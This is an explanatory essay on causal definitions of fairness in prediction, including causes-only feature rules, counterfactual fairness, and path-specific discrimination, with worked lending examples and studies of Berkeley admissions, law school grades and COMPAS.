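The slides *When Shifts Happen*, by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, give accuracies for Nastl and Hardt's three sets of features. In new domains, a method that combines many decision trees scored 69.9 percent with the causal features, 76.7 with the arguably causal ones and 77.0 with all features. Invariant risk minimisation scored 61.2, 63.0 and 64.9. More features don't always help, since an ordinary neural network scored slightly higher with the arguably causal features (73.8) than with all of them (73.3).

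This is good advice for a lender that cares only about accuracy. But the best proxies for hidden savings may also be proxies for race. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that a model which exploits differences between environments may use sensitive information, and their advice assumes that the environments contain none.

These results bear only on the stability argument, not on the arguments about gaming and reasons, because the studies didn't measure whether people could fool a model or understand its decisions.

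### Symptoms are effects

A model that uses only the causes of what it predicts can discard important information. For example, a fever is a symptom of an infection, not a cause, but doctors use it to diagnose one. Machlanski and colleagues make this point with a similar case, and Nastl and Hardt found supporting evidence in their data. In all five tasks where they could identify effects of the target, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. In two of the five, models that used only the effects did extremely badly.

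Symptoms can also fail the invariance test while remaining good evidence. Suppose 90 percent of people with a disease have a fever and 10 percent of people without it do. Where 10 percent of patients have the disease, half of those with a fever are ill. Where only 1 percent have it, about 8 percent of those with a fever are ill. Fever fails the test because $P(\text{disease} \mid \text{fever})$ differs between the two places, even though the disease produces fever at the same rate in both. A doctor who knows how common the disease is in each place can correct the forecast and still use fever as evidence.

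Even with a complete and correct causal diagram, a developer would have reason to use more than the causes. The target's Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant, consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) tested the boundary's value on 3,450 artificial prediction tasks. Restricting a model to the true boundary reduced the median error by 2 to 35 percent, depending on the type of model. They also found that leaving out a feature that belongs in the boundary does more harm than including one that doesn't, so a developer who is unsure about a feature has some reason to include it.

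An effect of the outcome being predicted can have other causes, and these can include protected attributes. For example, a disease might raise a blood marker that is also naturally higher in men. Even if sex has no influence on who gets the disease, a woman is more likely to be ill than a man with the same high reading, because being male could account for part of his. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) describes this pattern as a hazard, since a model can come to depend on a protected attribute that has no causal effect on the outcome. In the blood test, though, ignoring sex would mean misreading the result. A rule that allowed only causes of the disease would exclude both the marker and the patient's sex.

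### Real causes that remain forbidden

The rule also allows information that many people want excluded. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, stresses that law and morality restrict the use of race, sex and similar traits even when using them is rational. In one of Hellman's examples, the law bars a life insurer from using genetic information even though it predicts claims. A gene that causes a fatal disease clearly causes early claims too, so the ban needs a justification other than a lack of causation, perhaps that people don't choose their genes.

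Being a cause of the outcome is neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to be lawful, as two examples in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) illustrate. European insurers could use actuarial data to set prices by sex until 2012, when a ruling by the European Court of Justice ended the practice. In the second example, a lender rejects someone for owning an Android phone instead of an iPhone. Sargeant and Magnusson think one could fairly object that this penalises her for what she spent on a phone, but UK law would permit it because neither income nor spending habits are protected. Their account of which features are legitimate under UK law does, however, consider the process that truly generates an outcome.

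### Finding out what the causes are

A developer who accepts the rule still needs a list of causes, and Nastl and Hardt found few uncontroversial ones when they tried to make one. They were confident that 4 of the 25 features in their diabetes data were causes, and considered another 13 arguable. In their intensive-care data, they were confident about 5 of 7,491 features. They counted sex as a cause but noted that researchers dispute whether something nobody can manipulate qualifies.

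Software that infers causes from data doesn't settle which features are causes. One standard algorithm classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is plainly a result. Wan and colleagues tested such software on artificial data with known answers and found that it was often too slow to finish. One method completed 9.4 percent of the tasks with 80 features and none with 100. When the methods did finish, models trained on the features they selected rarely beat models trained on all the features. Real data don't come with known answers, and *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016), a response to the paper that introduced invariant causal prediction, warns that analysts can seldom check a causal discovery method with the data at hand, and so don't know whether to trust its output.

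Experiments can establish what causes what, and in a few fields they are easy to run. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses a language model's internal features to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The features that causally contribute to the answer were the most reliable predictors when the inputs changed. Researchers can identify these features by altering the network's internal values and observing the answer, but a lender can't experiment on an applicant's savings in the same way.

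## What does counterfactual fairness forbid, and is its question well posed?

Under the causes-only rule, whether a feature may be used depends on how it relates to default. Counterfactual fairness starts instead from the protected attribute. It requires that an applicant's forecast be the same as it would have been had she belonged to the other group. People who complain that they were denied a loan because of their race often have this comparison in mind.

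Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the requirement its standard definition. Let $A$ be group membership, $X$ the applicant's other features, and $U$ the unobserved factors in a structural causal model. A predictor $\hat{Y}$ is counterfactually fair if

$$P(\hat{Y}(a,U)=y \mid X=x, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}(a',U)=y \mid X=x, A=a)$$

for every possible forecast $y$ and every other group $a'$. Both sides start from the same evidence, namely the applicant's actual features and group. The left side describes the forecast she gets as she is, and the right side describes the one she would have got in group $a'$. The definition uses probabilities because the evidence usually leaves some doubt about $U$. As before, putting her in group $a'$ means recomputing everything that group membership influences, not just editing the field on her form.

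Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only features that are not descendants of the protected attribute, because changing the attribute then changes none of the model's inputs. An attribute's causes are not its descendants, so a model that protects an applicant's race could still use the race of the applicant's mother. Kusner and colleagues answer that anyone who finds this odd should protect the mother's race too. The result is little help to the lender, because all its other features are descendants of group membership. A model built this way would have no inputs and would give everyone 15 percent. But a model can also use descendants and be counterfactually fair if their dependence on the attribute cancels out.

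### The same income, different forecasts

Suppose that income, in thousands, is $X = U - 10A$, where $A$ is 1 for the second group and 0 for the first. $U$ covers everything else that affects earnings and has the same distribution in both groups, with an average of 50. Suppose too that an applicant's chance of default is $60 - X$ percent. Average incomes are then 50 in the first group and 40 in the second, so the default rates are 10 and 20 percent, as in the two-group example.

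Take an applicant from the second group who earns 40. To find her counterfactual income, we infer her unobserved factors, $U = 40 + 10 = 50$, then change $A$ from 1 to 0 and recompute her income, which becomes 50. A model that predicts from income forecasts 20 percent for her but would have forecast 10 percent had she been in the first group, so it violates counterfactual fairness even if it never receives the group field. A model that predicts from $U$ satisfies it, since her $U$ is 50 either way. With groups of equal size, the most accurate forecast from $U$ alone is $65 - U$ percent, so her forecast is 15 percent in both cases.

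To calculate $U = X + 10A$, however, the lender must know her group. An applicant from the first group who also earns 40 has a $U$ of 40 and gets a forecast of 25 percent. Two people with the same income therefore get forecasts 10 points apart because they belong to different groups. Withholding the attribute rules out such a difference. A defender of counterfactual fairness would say that the two incomes are not equivalent, since one applicant reached 40 despite a handicap of 10.

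Kusner and colleagues give an example in which withholding the protected attribute, race, makes a model unfair. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone will overcharge them. If its model also uses the driver's race, it can correct for the effect of race on colour preference. In a linear model, this is equivalent to predicting from aggressiveness itself.

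The insurer's correction makes its forecasts more accurate because race has no effect on accidents. The lender's correction makes its forecasts less accurate because group membership affects income, which in turn affects default. Every forecast the lender makes from $U$ is 5 points too low for the second group and 5 points too high for the first.

One objection is that the applicant will have to repay the loan out of 40, not 50. Ricardo Silva, one of the paper's authors, addresses this in a later note, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He asks whether a lender helps a disadvantaged applicant by discounting a real risk, and answers that society could share the cost of failure, for instance through public funds or tax incentives for banks. A lender could also screen out extreme cases with an ordinary forecast and rank the remaining applicants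 with the counterfactually fair one. That seems a reasonable policy, but it implies that the fair forecast isn't an estimate of what will happen.

### When the gap isn't 10

The correction is only as accurate as the assumed gap. Suppose that membership of the second group actually lowers income by 6, but the lender still adds 10. The applicant's forecast remains 15 percent. In the first group she would have earned 46 and her forecast would have been $65 - 46 = 19$ percent, so the model favours her by 4 points because of her group. If membership actually lowers income by 15, she would have earned 55 in the first group and her forecast would have been 10 percent, so the model still penalises her by 5 points.

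In general, if the true gap is $d$ and the lender assumes $g$, its estimate of the unobserved factors is

$$\hat{U} = X + gA = U + (g-d)A$$

and the forecast depends on group membership unless $g = d$. Making no correction amounts to setting $g = 0$. A wrong correction therefore beats none as long as the assumed gap is positive and less than twice the true one.

Subtracting one group's average income from the other's estimates the gap correctly if $U$ has the same average in both groups of applicants. The average of $U$ may differ, though, because people choose whether to apply. If members of the second group tend to apply only when they earn unusually well for their group, the difference in average incomes will understate how much membership lowers income.

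Silva discusses a case of this kind from a 2022 paper by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic. A disability halves the time a student can study, but she still does well enough to apply to law school. She is probably exceptional, but so are the other disabled applicants, so a model that compares her only with them would treat her as average. Silva replies that, under a correct causal model, she would have scored higher without the disability and should therefore rank above a non-disabled applicant with the same score. Both points seem right. She deserves credit under the definition, but a developer who estimates the disability's effect on scores from applicants alone may fail to give it to her.

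### Predicting law school grades

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, to predict first-year grades from race, sex, college grades and scores on the law school entrance exam (the LSAT). They assumed that race and sex influence college grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades, so a model could not safely use any of the observed features.

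They therefore built two models on unobserved factors. For the first, they assumed that a single hidden quantity, the student's knowledge, influences all three results and has the same distribution whatever the student's race or sex. They estimated each student's knowledge from the data and predicted first-year grades from those estimates. For the second, they predicted college grades and exam scores from race and sex, and kept only how far each student was above or below the prediction. This adjustment resembles adding 10 to the incomes of the second group.

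| Model | Typical error (root mean squared) |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 |
| Race and sex withheld | 0.894 |
| Leftovers | 0.918 |
| Knowledge | 0.929 |

Counterfactual fairness raised the prediction error by 5 percent with the residuals and 6 percent with the knowledge estimate, compared with the model that used every feature. These increases are modest, but even the model with every feature predicted grades poorly.

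They also checked whether the two ordinary models were unfair by simulating the same students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions of the model with all features, and somewhat less so those of the model without race and sex. Changing sex made little difference to either. But the simulation assumed that the knowledge model was true and couldn't test it, so the finding that the ordinary models were unfair depends on that model's account of law school being right.

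### Two theories, one dataset

More data would not remove this dependence on assumptions. Suppose a third of the second group earns 30, a third earns 40 and a third earns 50, while incomes in the first group are 40, 50 or 60. The table gives two theories of what members of the second group would have earned if they had belonged to the first.

| Actual income in the second group | Income in the first group, theory 1 | Income in the first group, theory 2 |
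|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 50 | 60 | 40 |

Theory 1 is the equation $X = U - 10A$. Under theory 2, two thirds of the second group earn 20 less because they belong to it, and the rest earn 10 more. Both theories imply the same incomes in each group and the same average loss of 10. They even predict the same results for an impossible experiment that assigned people to groups at random from birth. Yet our applicant, who earns 40, would have earned 50 in the first group under theory 1 and 60 under theory 2. Under theory 1, the forecast $65 - (X + 10A)$ gives her 15 percent in either group. Under theory 2, it would have given her 5 percent in the first group, so the model is not counterfactually fair.

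Theory 2 is strange, but less extreme departures from theory 1 cause the same problem. Someone who had lived in the other group would have met different employers and had different luck, so her place in the income ranking might well have changed. Kusner and colleagues therefore advise developers to treat such assumptions as provisional conjectures.

A weaker criterion would require only that forecasts have the same distribution across the population under $do(A=0)$ and $do(A=1)$, which an experiment could check in principle. Kusner and colleagues reject this because a model could pass while discriminating strongly against half of the people and strongly in favour of the other half. Counterfactual fairness is attractive because it requires fairness to each individual, but that same requirement makes it impossible to test with data.

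### How wide are the bounds?

A more cautious approach is to report the range of answers that the data allow. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) does this for the COMPAS risk score. It assumes a causal diagram but not the form of the diagram's equations. A program repeatedly samples equations and distributions of hidden factors that fit the data, and calculates the counterfactual effect each time. The middle 95 percent of the results form an interval, which reflects both the limited sample and the uncertainty that more data of the same kind would not remove. The search is feasible because every variable in the data has only two values, so a hidden factor needs only a limited number of states (17 in the simplest case) to represent every possibility.

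The intervals are wide. For women charged with a misdemeanour who have at most two prior offences, being male would have raised the chance of a high score by between 8 and 47 percentage points. For women charged with a felony who have more than two priors, it would have lowered the chance by between 2 and 41 points. The intervals for the other two combinations of charge and record include zero. For defendants under 30 with a misdemeanour charge and more than two priors, being over 30 would have raised the chance of a high score by between 3 and 37 points. An auditor could conclude from some of these intervals that sex or age affects the score, but not whether the effect is small or large.

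The effect of race was exactly zero, and Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race. Yet African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. The effect is zero because the causal diagram, produced with a standard algorithm and some background assumptions, contains no causal route from race to the score, not even through a defendant's criminal record. In this diagram, the whole gap has to come from unobserved factors that influence both race and the score.

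They suggest zip code as one such factor. In the lender's diagram the arrow runs the other way, from group membership to zip code. If race also affects defendants' zip codes, and zip code or something that follows from it affects the score, then race does affect the score. Rho and colleagues argue that the gap should count as unfair even though their diagram doesn't treat it as an effect of race. The result for race looks more precise than the results for sex and age, but it only reflects an assumption already built into the diagram.

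### Is it just demographic parity?

Much of this difficulty would disappear if counterfactual fairness were equivalent to a simple statistical test. The usual candidate is demographic parity, which requires forecasts to have the same distribution in every group. The lender's forecasts from $U$ meet this requirement, because in each group a third of the applicants get a forecast of 5 percent, a third get 15 percent and a third get 25 percent.

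Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity nearly always go together. If fair forecasts depend only on unobserved factors that are distributed alike across groups, the forecasts are distributed alike too, and Silva accepts the argument for that special case. But a counterfactually fair model may also use features that differ between groups without being effects of group membership. For example, people from two groups might tend to have different birthplaces, even though group membership doesn't cause anyone's birthplace. A model that uses birthplace can then be counterfactually fair without giving both groups the same distribution of forecasts.

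The dispute is mainly about the converse, that parity implies counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies parity, declare its output to be an estimate of the unobserved factor, and define a new predictor that returns this factor. The factor has the same distribution in both groups, as it should, and by definition it stays fixed when group membership changes, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

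Silva objects that calling a number an unobserved factor doesn't make it one. The lender's forecast is calculated from income and group, so what it would have been if the applicant had belonged to a different group depends on what their income would have been. The three incomes in the table illustrate this. The forecast $65 - (X + 10A)$ satisfies parity under both theories, because both predict the same data, but it is counterfactually fair only under theory 1.

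Silva's own counterexample uses bell-shaped distributions. A model scores each person by how far their income is from their group's average, in standard deviations:

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}$$

The scores have the same distribution in every group, so parity holds. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the income a person would have in one group and the income they would have in the other. If someone scores $s$ in their actual group, their score in the other group would have mean $\rho s$ and variance $1-\rho^2$. The two scores are certain to agree only if $\rho = 1$. We observe each person's income in only one group, so no dataset can be used to estimate $\rho$.

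Rosenblatt and Witter partly anticipated this. They note that Nilforoshan and colleagues had already shown that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed, and say that their own result lets the analyst choose the model. On that reading, the result shows only that every predictor with parity is counterfactually fair under some causal model. This is much weaker than the paper's title suggests, and it does not show that the predictor is fair to an applicant whose circumstances fit a different model.

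Their experiments are a better argument for parity. On the law school data, they took ordinary predictions, rescaled them within each group as in Silva's formula, and put them back on a common scale. The resulting predictions had an error of 0.919, compared with 0.936 for their version of the knowledge model, and both sets passed a statistical test for parity. A developer who only wants parity can evidently get it without a causal model.

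Rosenblatt and Witter also found that the methods ranked individuals very differently. In a sample of 40 Black men, the simple rescaling kept the order of the ordinary predictions, whereas the causal methods reshuffled it. They think a fair method should preserve the order within a group. Silva replies that methods using different information will naturally disagree when grades are this hard to predict, and that even the order of the ordinary predictions matched the students' actual grades poorly.

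### When a statistical test is enough

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) explains more carefully when a test on groups can replace the counterfactual one. This depends on how the protected attribute came to be associated with the outcome in the data.

Under certain assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity if race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits one. If the protected attribute and the outcome are associated because both affect who enters the dataset, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds, which requires the same distribution of predictions in each group among people with the same outcome. This can happen with data from lab tests, which sick people and richer people are both likelier to have. If people enter the dataset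 based on their features and protected attribute, as when a bank has records only of people who chose to deal with it, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to calibration, which requires the outcome to be equally common in each group among people with the same prediction.

They checked this on census income data to which they added an artificial protected attribute and each kind of bias in turn. In each case, the counterfactually fair model came within half a percentage point of satisfying the matching test and missed the other two by much more. With faulty records, it was less accurate than an ordinary model on the biased data (77 against 83 percent) but more accurate on unbiased data (82 against 80). So if the records are wrong, some of the apparent loss of accuracy from fairness is not real.

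This would be very useful to an auditor, but the lender can't rely on it, because the equivalences assume that the protected attribute has no real effect on the outcome and shares no hidden cause with the features or the outcome. The first assumption fails in the lender's diagram, where group membership lowers income and low income causes default. Anthis and Veitch also show that, under their assumptions, training a model with the group field and then averaging its forecasts over the groups produces a fair predictor. If the lender tried this with income, its model would learn to forecast $60 - X$ and ignore the group field. Averaging would then change nothing, and our applicant would still get 20 percent instead of 10.

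### Can anyone change race and keep the person?

Everything so far assumes that "had she belonged to the other group" describes a definite situation, even if we can't find out what would have happened in it. Some philosophers and legal scholars deny this. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) summarizes Kohler-Hausmann (2019) as arguing that the counterfactual model is the wrong way to detect discrimination in both law and social science.

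Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, develop the objection through a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. Causal analysts draw one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission, and ask what would happen if they changed one and left the other alone. This requires modularity, the assumption that each arrow represents a separate mechanism, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged.

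They argue that modularity fails for sex and race because many of the supposed effects of these categories are part of what the categories are. They compare this to Catholicism. A rock that breaks a window exists independently of the window, but belief in the Pope's authority is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so being Catholic doesn't cause that belief in the same way. If all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass for Saturday services at a temple, it would be odd to keep calculating the effects of being Catholic as if the word still meant the same thing. Likewise, they say, the fact that mathematics departments attract more men is part of what sex means in our society.

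They add an argument about why discrimination is wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational and perhaps cruel, but nothing else in anyone's life depends on their earlobes. If earlobe type determined which careers people thought suitable for them, rejecting someone for it would be wrong in a different way. So a model that isolates race from all its social consequences removes what makes racial discrimination matter.

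The earlobe argument is persuasive about what makes discrimination a special wrong, but less persuasive as a reason to think our applicant's counterfactual income is meaningless. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann allow that a particular Catholic can reject the Pope without changing what Catholicism is, and the lender is likewise asking about one applicant in an otherwise unchanged society. Their objection still matters, though, because the lender gets its correction of 10 from whole groups. If it used that number to predict what would happen once the groups had equal incomes, it would be assuming that group membership has the same effects in a very different society.

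Vagueness seems to me the harder problem for the lender's calculation. For example, Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom a court rates as high-risk, and ask which White counterpart we should compare him with. The counterpart might have been born to White parents, or to Bob's own parents if they had been born to White parents. He might have grown up in the same mostly Black neighbourhood or in a mostly White one. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue more generally that a counterfactual depends on which imagined worlds count as similar enough to ours, and that different choices can lead to contradictory verdicts.

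The choice changes the gap the lender calculates. Suppose our applicant would have earned 44 if employers had treated her as a member of the first group from her first job onward, and 50 if her family had also had that group's wealth and schools. Her gap is either 4 or 10. Unlike the earlier case, in which the lender assumed the wrong gap, both numbers here are correct answers to different questions, so more data could not settle which one to use.

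### Perceptions and components

One reply is to study perceived race instead of race itself. Researchers can randomise the names on job applications, and Kusner and colleagues describe this as an intervention on one aspect of race, how others perceive it. The question is then clear, because the researchers know exactly what they changed. (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that most interpretations of such experiments repeat the mistake about what race is, but the experiments still measure how a decision-maker responds to a name.)

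Testing the effect of perceived race works well for an employer who reads names, but it does little for a lender whose model receives neither the applicant's group nor her name. Changing her perceived race would not change the model's forecast, so the model would pass, even though the forecast still reflects the reduction of 10 caused by her group membership. Counterfactual fairness was meant to detect that effect, so asking about perceived race replaces the original question with a narrower one.

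The other reply divides race into components. Kusner and colleagues treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Silva argues that some aspects of race could still be causes even though race is complex and no single intervention controls all of it. This seems right, and it suggests a better use for the lender's equation. The lender can ask what the applicant would have earned if employers had not underpaid her, instead of what she would have earned as a member of the other group. The question about underpayment is much more definite, and wage studies could provide evidence on the average answer, though not on what she herself would have earned.

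With these changes, the criterion keeps much of its practical value. A developer has to state which effects of group membership the model should disregard, defend an estimate of their size, and report how the forecast changes under other plausible estimates. If the lender keeps the same formula, correcting for the 4 from employers gives our applicant a forecast of 21 percent, and correcting for the full 10 gives 15 percent. The developer can't claim that the model treats each person exactly as it would have if they had belonged to another group. The criterion also doesn't settle whether the lender should correct for employers alone or for her family's wealth and schooling as well. That depends on which causal routes from group membership to the forecast are acceptable.

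## Which causal routes from a protected trait may a decision rely on?

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of group membership on a prediction, whatever the causal route. Most people would allow some of these effects and forbid others. The usual example is Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions, where the admission rate was 9 percentage points higher for men than for women overall, but men's lead disappears within departments.

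| Department | A | B | C | D | E | F | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men applying | 825 | 560 | 325 | 417 | 191 | 373 | 2,691 |
| Women applying | 108 | 25 | 593 | 375 | 393 | 341 | 1,835 |
| Men admitted | 62% | 63% | 37% | 33% | 28% | 6% | 45% |
| Women admitted | 82% | 68% | 34% | 35% | 24% | 7% | 30% |

Women did better than men in four of the six departments, yet their overall rate was 15 points lower. Half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7 percent of the women did. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, who analysed the university's data in 1975, found no pattern of discrimination by admissions committees. They blamed earlier schooling and socialization for steering women into crowded fields. (Many retellings add a lawsuit, but *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) reports that no such case seems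 to have existed.)

In the causal diagram, sex can affect admission directly or through choice of department. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, recount a thought experiment by the computer scientist Judea Pearl that isolates the direct arrow. Every woman keeps her choice of department but writes "male" on the form. If nothing unseen interferes, her sex's admission rate changes by

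$$\sum_d \big[P(\text{admit} \mid d, \text{man}) - P(\text{admit} \mid d, \text{woman})\big] \times P(d \mid \text{woman})$$

For the six departments this is almost zero, since committees would have admitted 30.3 percent of the women either way. This is partly luck, because Department A favoured women by 20 points, C and E favoured men by 3 and 4, and so few women applied to A that these differences cancel. If men instead kept their departments but wrote "female", their admission rate would rise by 7 points. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) weights each department's admission rates by its total number of applicants and gets 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women. None of these figures suggests bias against women overall, but an average near zero can hide departments that discriminate in opposite directions.

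### A hidden reason for choosing a department

The calculation fails if something unseen affects both the choice of department and admission, as the statistician William Kruskal pointed out to Bickel. For example, if the women who applied to engineering in 1973 were better qualified than the men, equal admission rates would be evidence of discrimination.

Bhadane and colleagues test for a direct effect while allowing for hidden factors of this kind. If sex affects admission only through department, then for every department $d$

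$$\max_s P(d, \text{admit} \mid s) + \max_s P(d, \text{reject} \mid s) \le 1$$

where $s$ is either men or women. They prove that any data satisfying this condition are compatible with no direct effect. Unfortunately, the left side can never exceed the share of men who apply to $d$ plus the share of women who do. If we treat the six departments as the whole university, that sum is at most 0.44. The data would pass even if every department had admitted all its men and none of its women, because an unseen difference between the applicants could explain it.

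Even a perfect measure of the direct effect would leave open whether the route through departments is acceptable. Some departments might have advertised in ways that put women off, or been known for treating them badly. The university might have given less money, and so fewer places, to the fields women preferred. The admissions table would look the same in all these cases, but the choice of department would be much harder to treat as an innocent explanation.

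### Resolving variables and proxies

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) ask the analyst to mark such judgements on the diagram. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if some route from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. They call this the sceptic's viewpoint, because it treats every route as suspect until someone justifies it. On the opposite, "benevolent" viewpoint, every route is acceptable unless it passes through a variable the analyst has marked as a proxy.

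These two viewpoints give the lender quite different models. A sceptical lender that accepts only income cannot use zip code, repayment history or phone brand, because group membership affects all three through savings. If the lender also accepts savings, it can use repayment history and phone brand, even though it never observes savings. Zip code remains forbidden because housing discrimination affects it directly. A benevolent lender that marks zip code and the group field as proxies can use income, repayment history and phone brand from the start.

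A predictor $R$ shows no proxy discrimination if setting the proxy $P$ from outside leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged:

$$P(R \mid do(P=p)) = P(R \mid do(P=p')) \quad \text{for all } p, p'$$

Deleting the proxy achieves this if the proxy affects no other feature. But suppose living in the South itself lowered an applicant's credit score by 20 points. The lender would then have to add 20 points to every Southerner's score, which requires keeping the zip code. It couldn't use the observed difference in scores between South and North as the correction, because group membership might affect both address and score.

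Statistics alone can't show whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, even after the analyst has marked the resolving variables. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this with two invented worlds. In one, group membership affects a feature $X_1$, which affects the outcome, and the best predictor uses $X_1$. In the other, group membership affects the outcome, which affects a feature $X_2$, and the best predictor adds group membership to $X_2$. They choose the numbers so that this sum equals $X_1$ and both worlds produce identical data. If $X_1$ is a resolving variable, only the second predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination.

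### The effect along one route

Marking a whole variable as acceptable or unacceptable can be too crude, because an analyst may accept one causal route through it and reject another. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defines discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along particular causal routes. To measure that effect, we change the attribute along those routes and hold it fixed along all others. Chiappa (2019) applied the same idea to counterfactual fairness, requiring that a person's prediction stay the same when the attribute changes along the unfair routes only.

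Leave savings out of the lender's diagram, and suppose as before that membership of the second group ($A=1$) lowers income $X$ by 10, from an average of 50. Let $Z$ be 1 for applicants in the South and 0 for those in the North, with

$$P(Z=1) = 0.2 + 0.02\,(50 - X) + 0.4A$$

The last term represents housing discrimination. As before, 20 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second are in the South. The lender's model does not use the group field. Its forecast, $\hat{Y} = 48 - 0.8X + 6Z$ percent, averages 9.2 percent for the first group and 20.8 percent for the second.

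For the housing route, we keep the income $X_0$ that an applicant would have in the first group and change group membership only where it affects zip code. Writing $Z(a, x)$ for the zip code of someone in group $a$ with income $x$, the effect is

$$E[48 - 0.8X_0 + 6Z(1, X_0)] - E[48 - 0.8X_0 + 6Z(0, X_0)] = 6 \times (0.6 - 0.2) = 2.4$$

The other routes follow in the same way.

| Route from group membership | Effect on forecast, in points |
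|---|---|
| Through income only | 8.0 |
| Through income, then zip code | 1.2 |
| Through zip code only | 2.4 |
| All routes | 11.6 |

A lender that accepts income as a resolving variable has to remove 2.4 points. One that objects to zip code as a proxy has to remove 3.6, and counterfactual fairness requires removing all 11.6. The route worth 1.2 points runs through both income and zip code, so a lender that accepts income and objects to zip code has to decide which judgement takes priority. (The effects add up neatly because the equations are linear. At Berkeley, changing men to women and women to men gave direct effects of different sizes.)

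The lender can remove just the 2.4 points by subtracting 2.4 from every forecast for the second group, but this requires the group field. Kilbertus and colleagues show that without it, a linear model like this one has to drop zip code altogether and lose the acceptable 1.2 points too. Withholding the attribute removes the direct effect completely, as *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) notes, but makes the indirect effects harder to separate.

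### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

Drago Plecko and Elias Bareinboim (2024) use a simpler diagram that analysts can apply to many problems. Besides the protected attribute and the outcome, it contains only mediators, which the attribute affects, and confounders, which are associated with the attribute but not caused by it. A gap between groups has a direct part, an indirect part that runs through the mediators, and a spurious part due to the confounders.

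We can apply this to the lender example with two changes. First, suppose the second group is younger on average and this age difference accounts for 2.5 of its income gap of 10, so membership itself lowers income by only 7.5. Second, suppose a loan officer adds 1 point to the forecast for everyone in that group.

| Step | Average forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Second group as it is | 21.8 | |
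| Remove the officer's extra point | 20.8 | 1.0 direct |
| Give its members the incomes and zip codes they would have had in the first group | 11.5 | 9.3 indirect |
| Compare with the actual first group | 9.2 | 2.3 spurious |

The analyst uses judgement to decide which mediators are a "business necessity", an idea borrowed from employment law. *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a research company that hires people with doctorates. If the lender counts income as a business necessity, 6.9 of the 9.3 indirect points become acceptable, and the 2.4 points from housing discrimination remain open to objection. If it also counts zip code, all 9.3 points become acceptable.

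Mahajan fitted a standard statistical model to the COMPAS data, and it was 32.6 percentage points more likely to predict reoffending for Black people than for White people. Mahajan's software package, *CausalFairnessInAction*, attributed 15.4 points of this gap to race directly, 7.1 to mediators such as prior offences, and 10.1 to confounders such as age and sex. Rho and colleagues analysed the COMPAS score itself and found no effect of race, because their causal diagram contained no route from race to the score.

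Mahajan's figures are best treated as an illustration, because they are hard to reconcile with each other. On law school data with no confounders, predicted average grades are 0.98 higher for White students than for Black students. The package splits this gap into 0.55 from race directly and 0.43 through mediators, yet it also estimates that changing a student's race would barely alter the prediction.

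Researchers also disagree about how to classify the spurious part. Mahajan counts it as disparate impact, the legal term for an unjustified disproportionate effect. Robertson and colleagues, summarising the same framework, call it legally admissible. Whether ten points of the COMPAS gap count as discrimination could therefore depend on which reading one follows.

### Exempting features instead of routes

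An employer may find it easier to name the features a job requires than to judge every route in a diagram. In *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues start from a list of critical features, such as a coding test for software engineers or weightlifting ability for firefighters. They divide the total disparity into an exempt part, which the critical features account for, and a remainder. The model may use other features, such as reference letters, only to the extent that they add no disparity.

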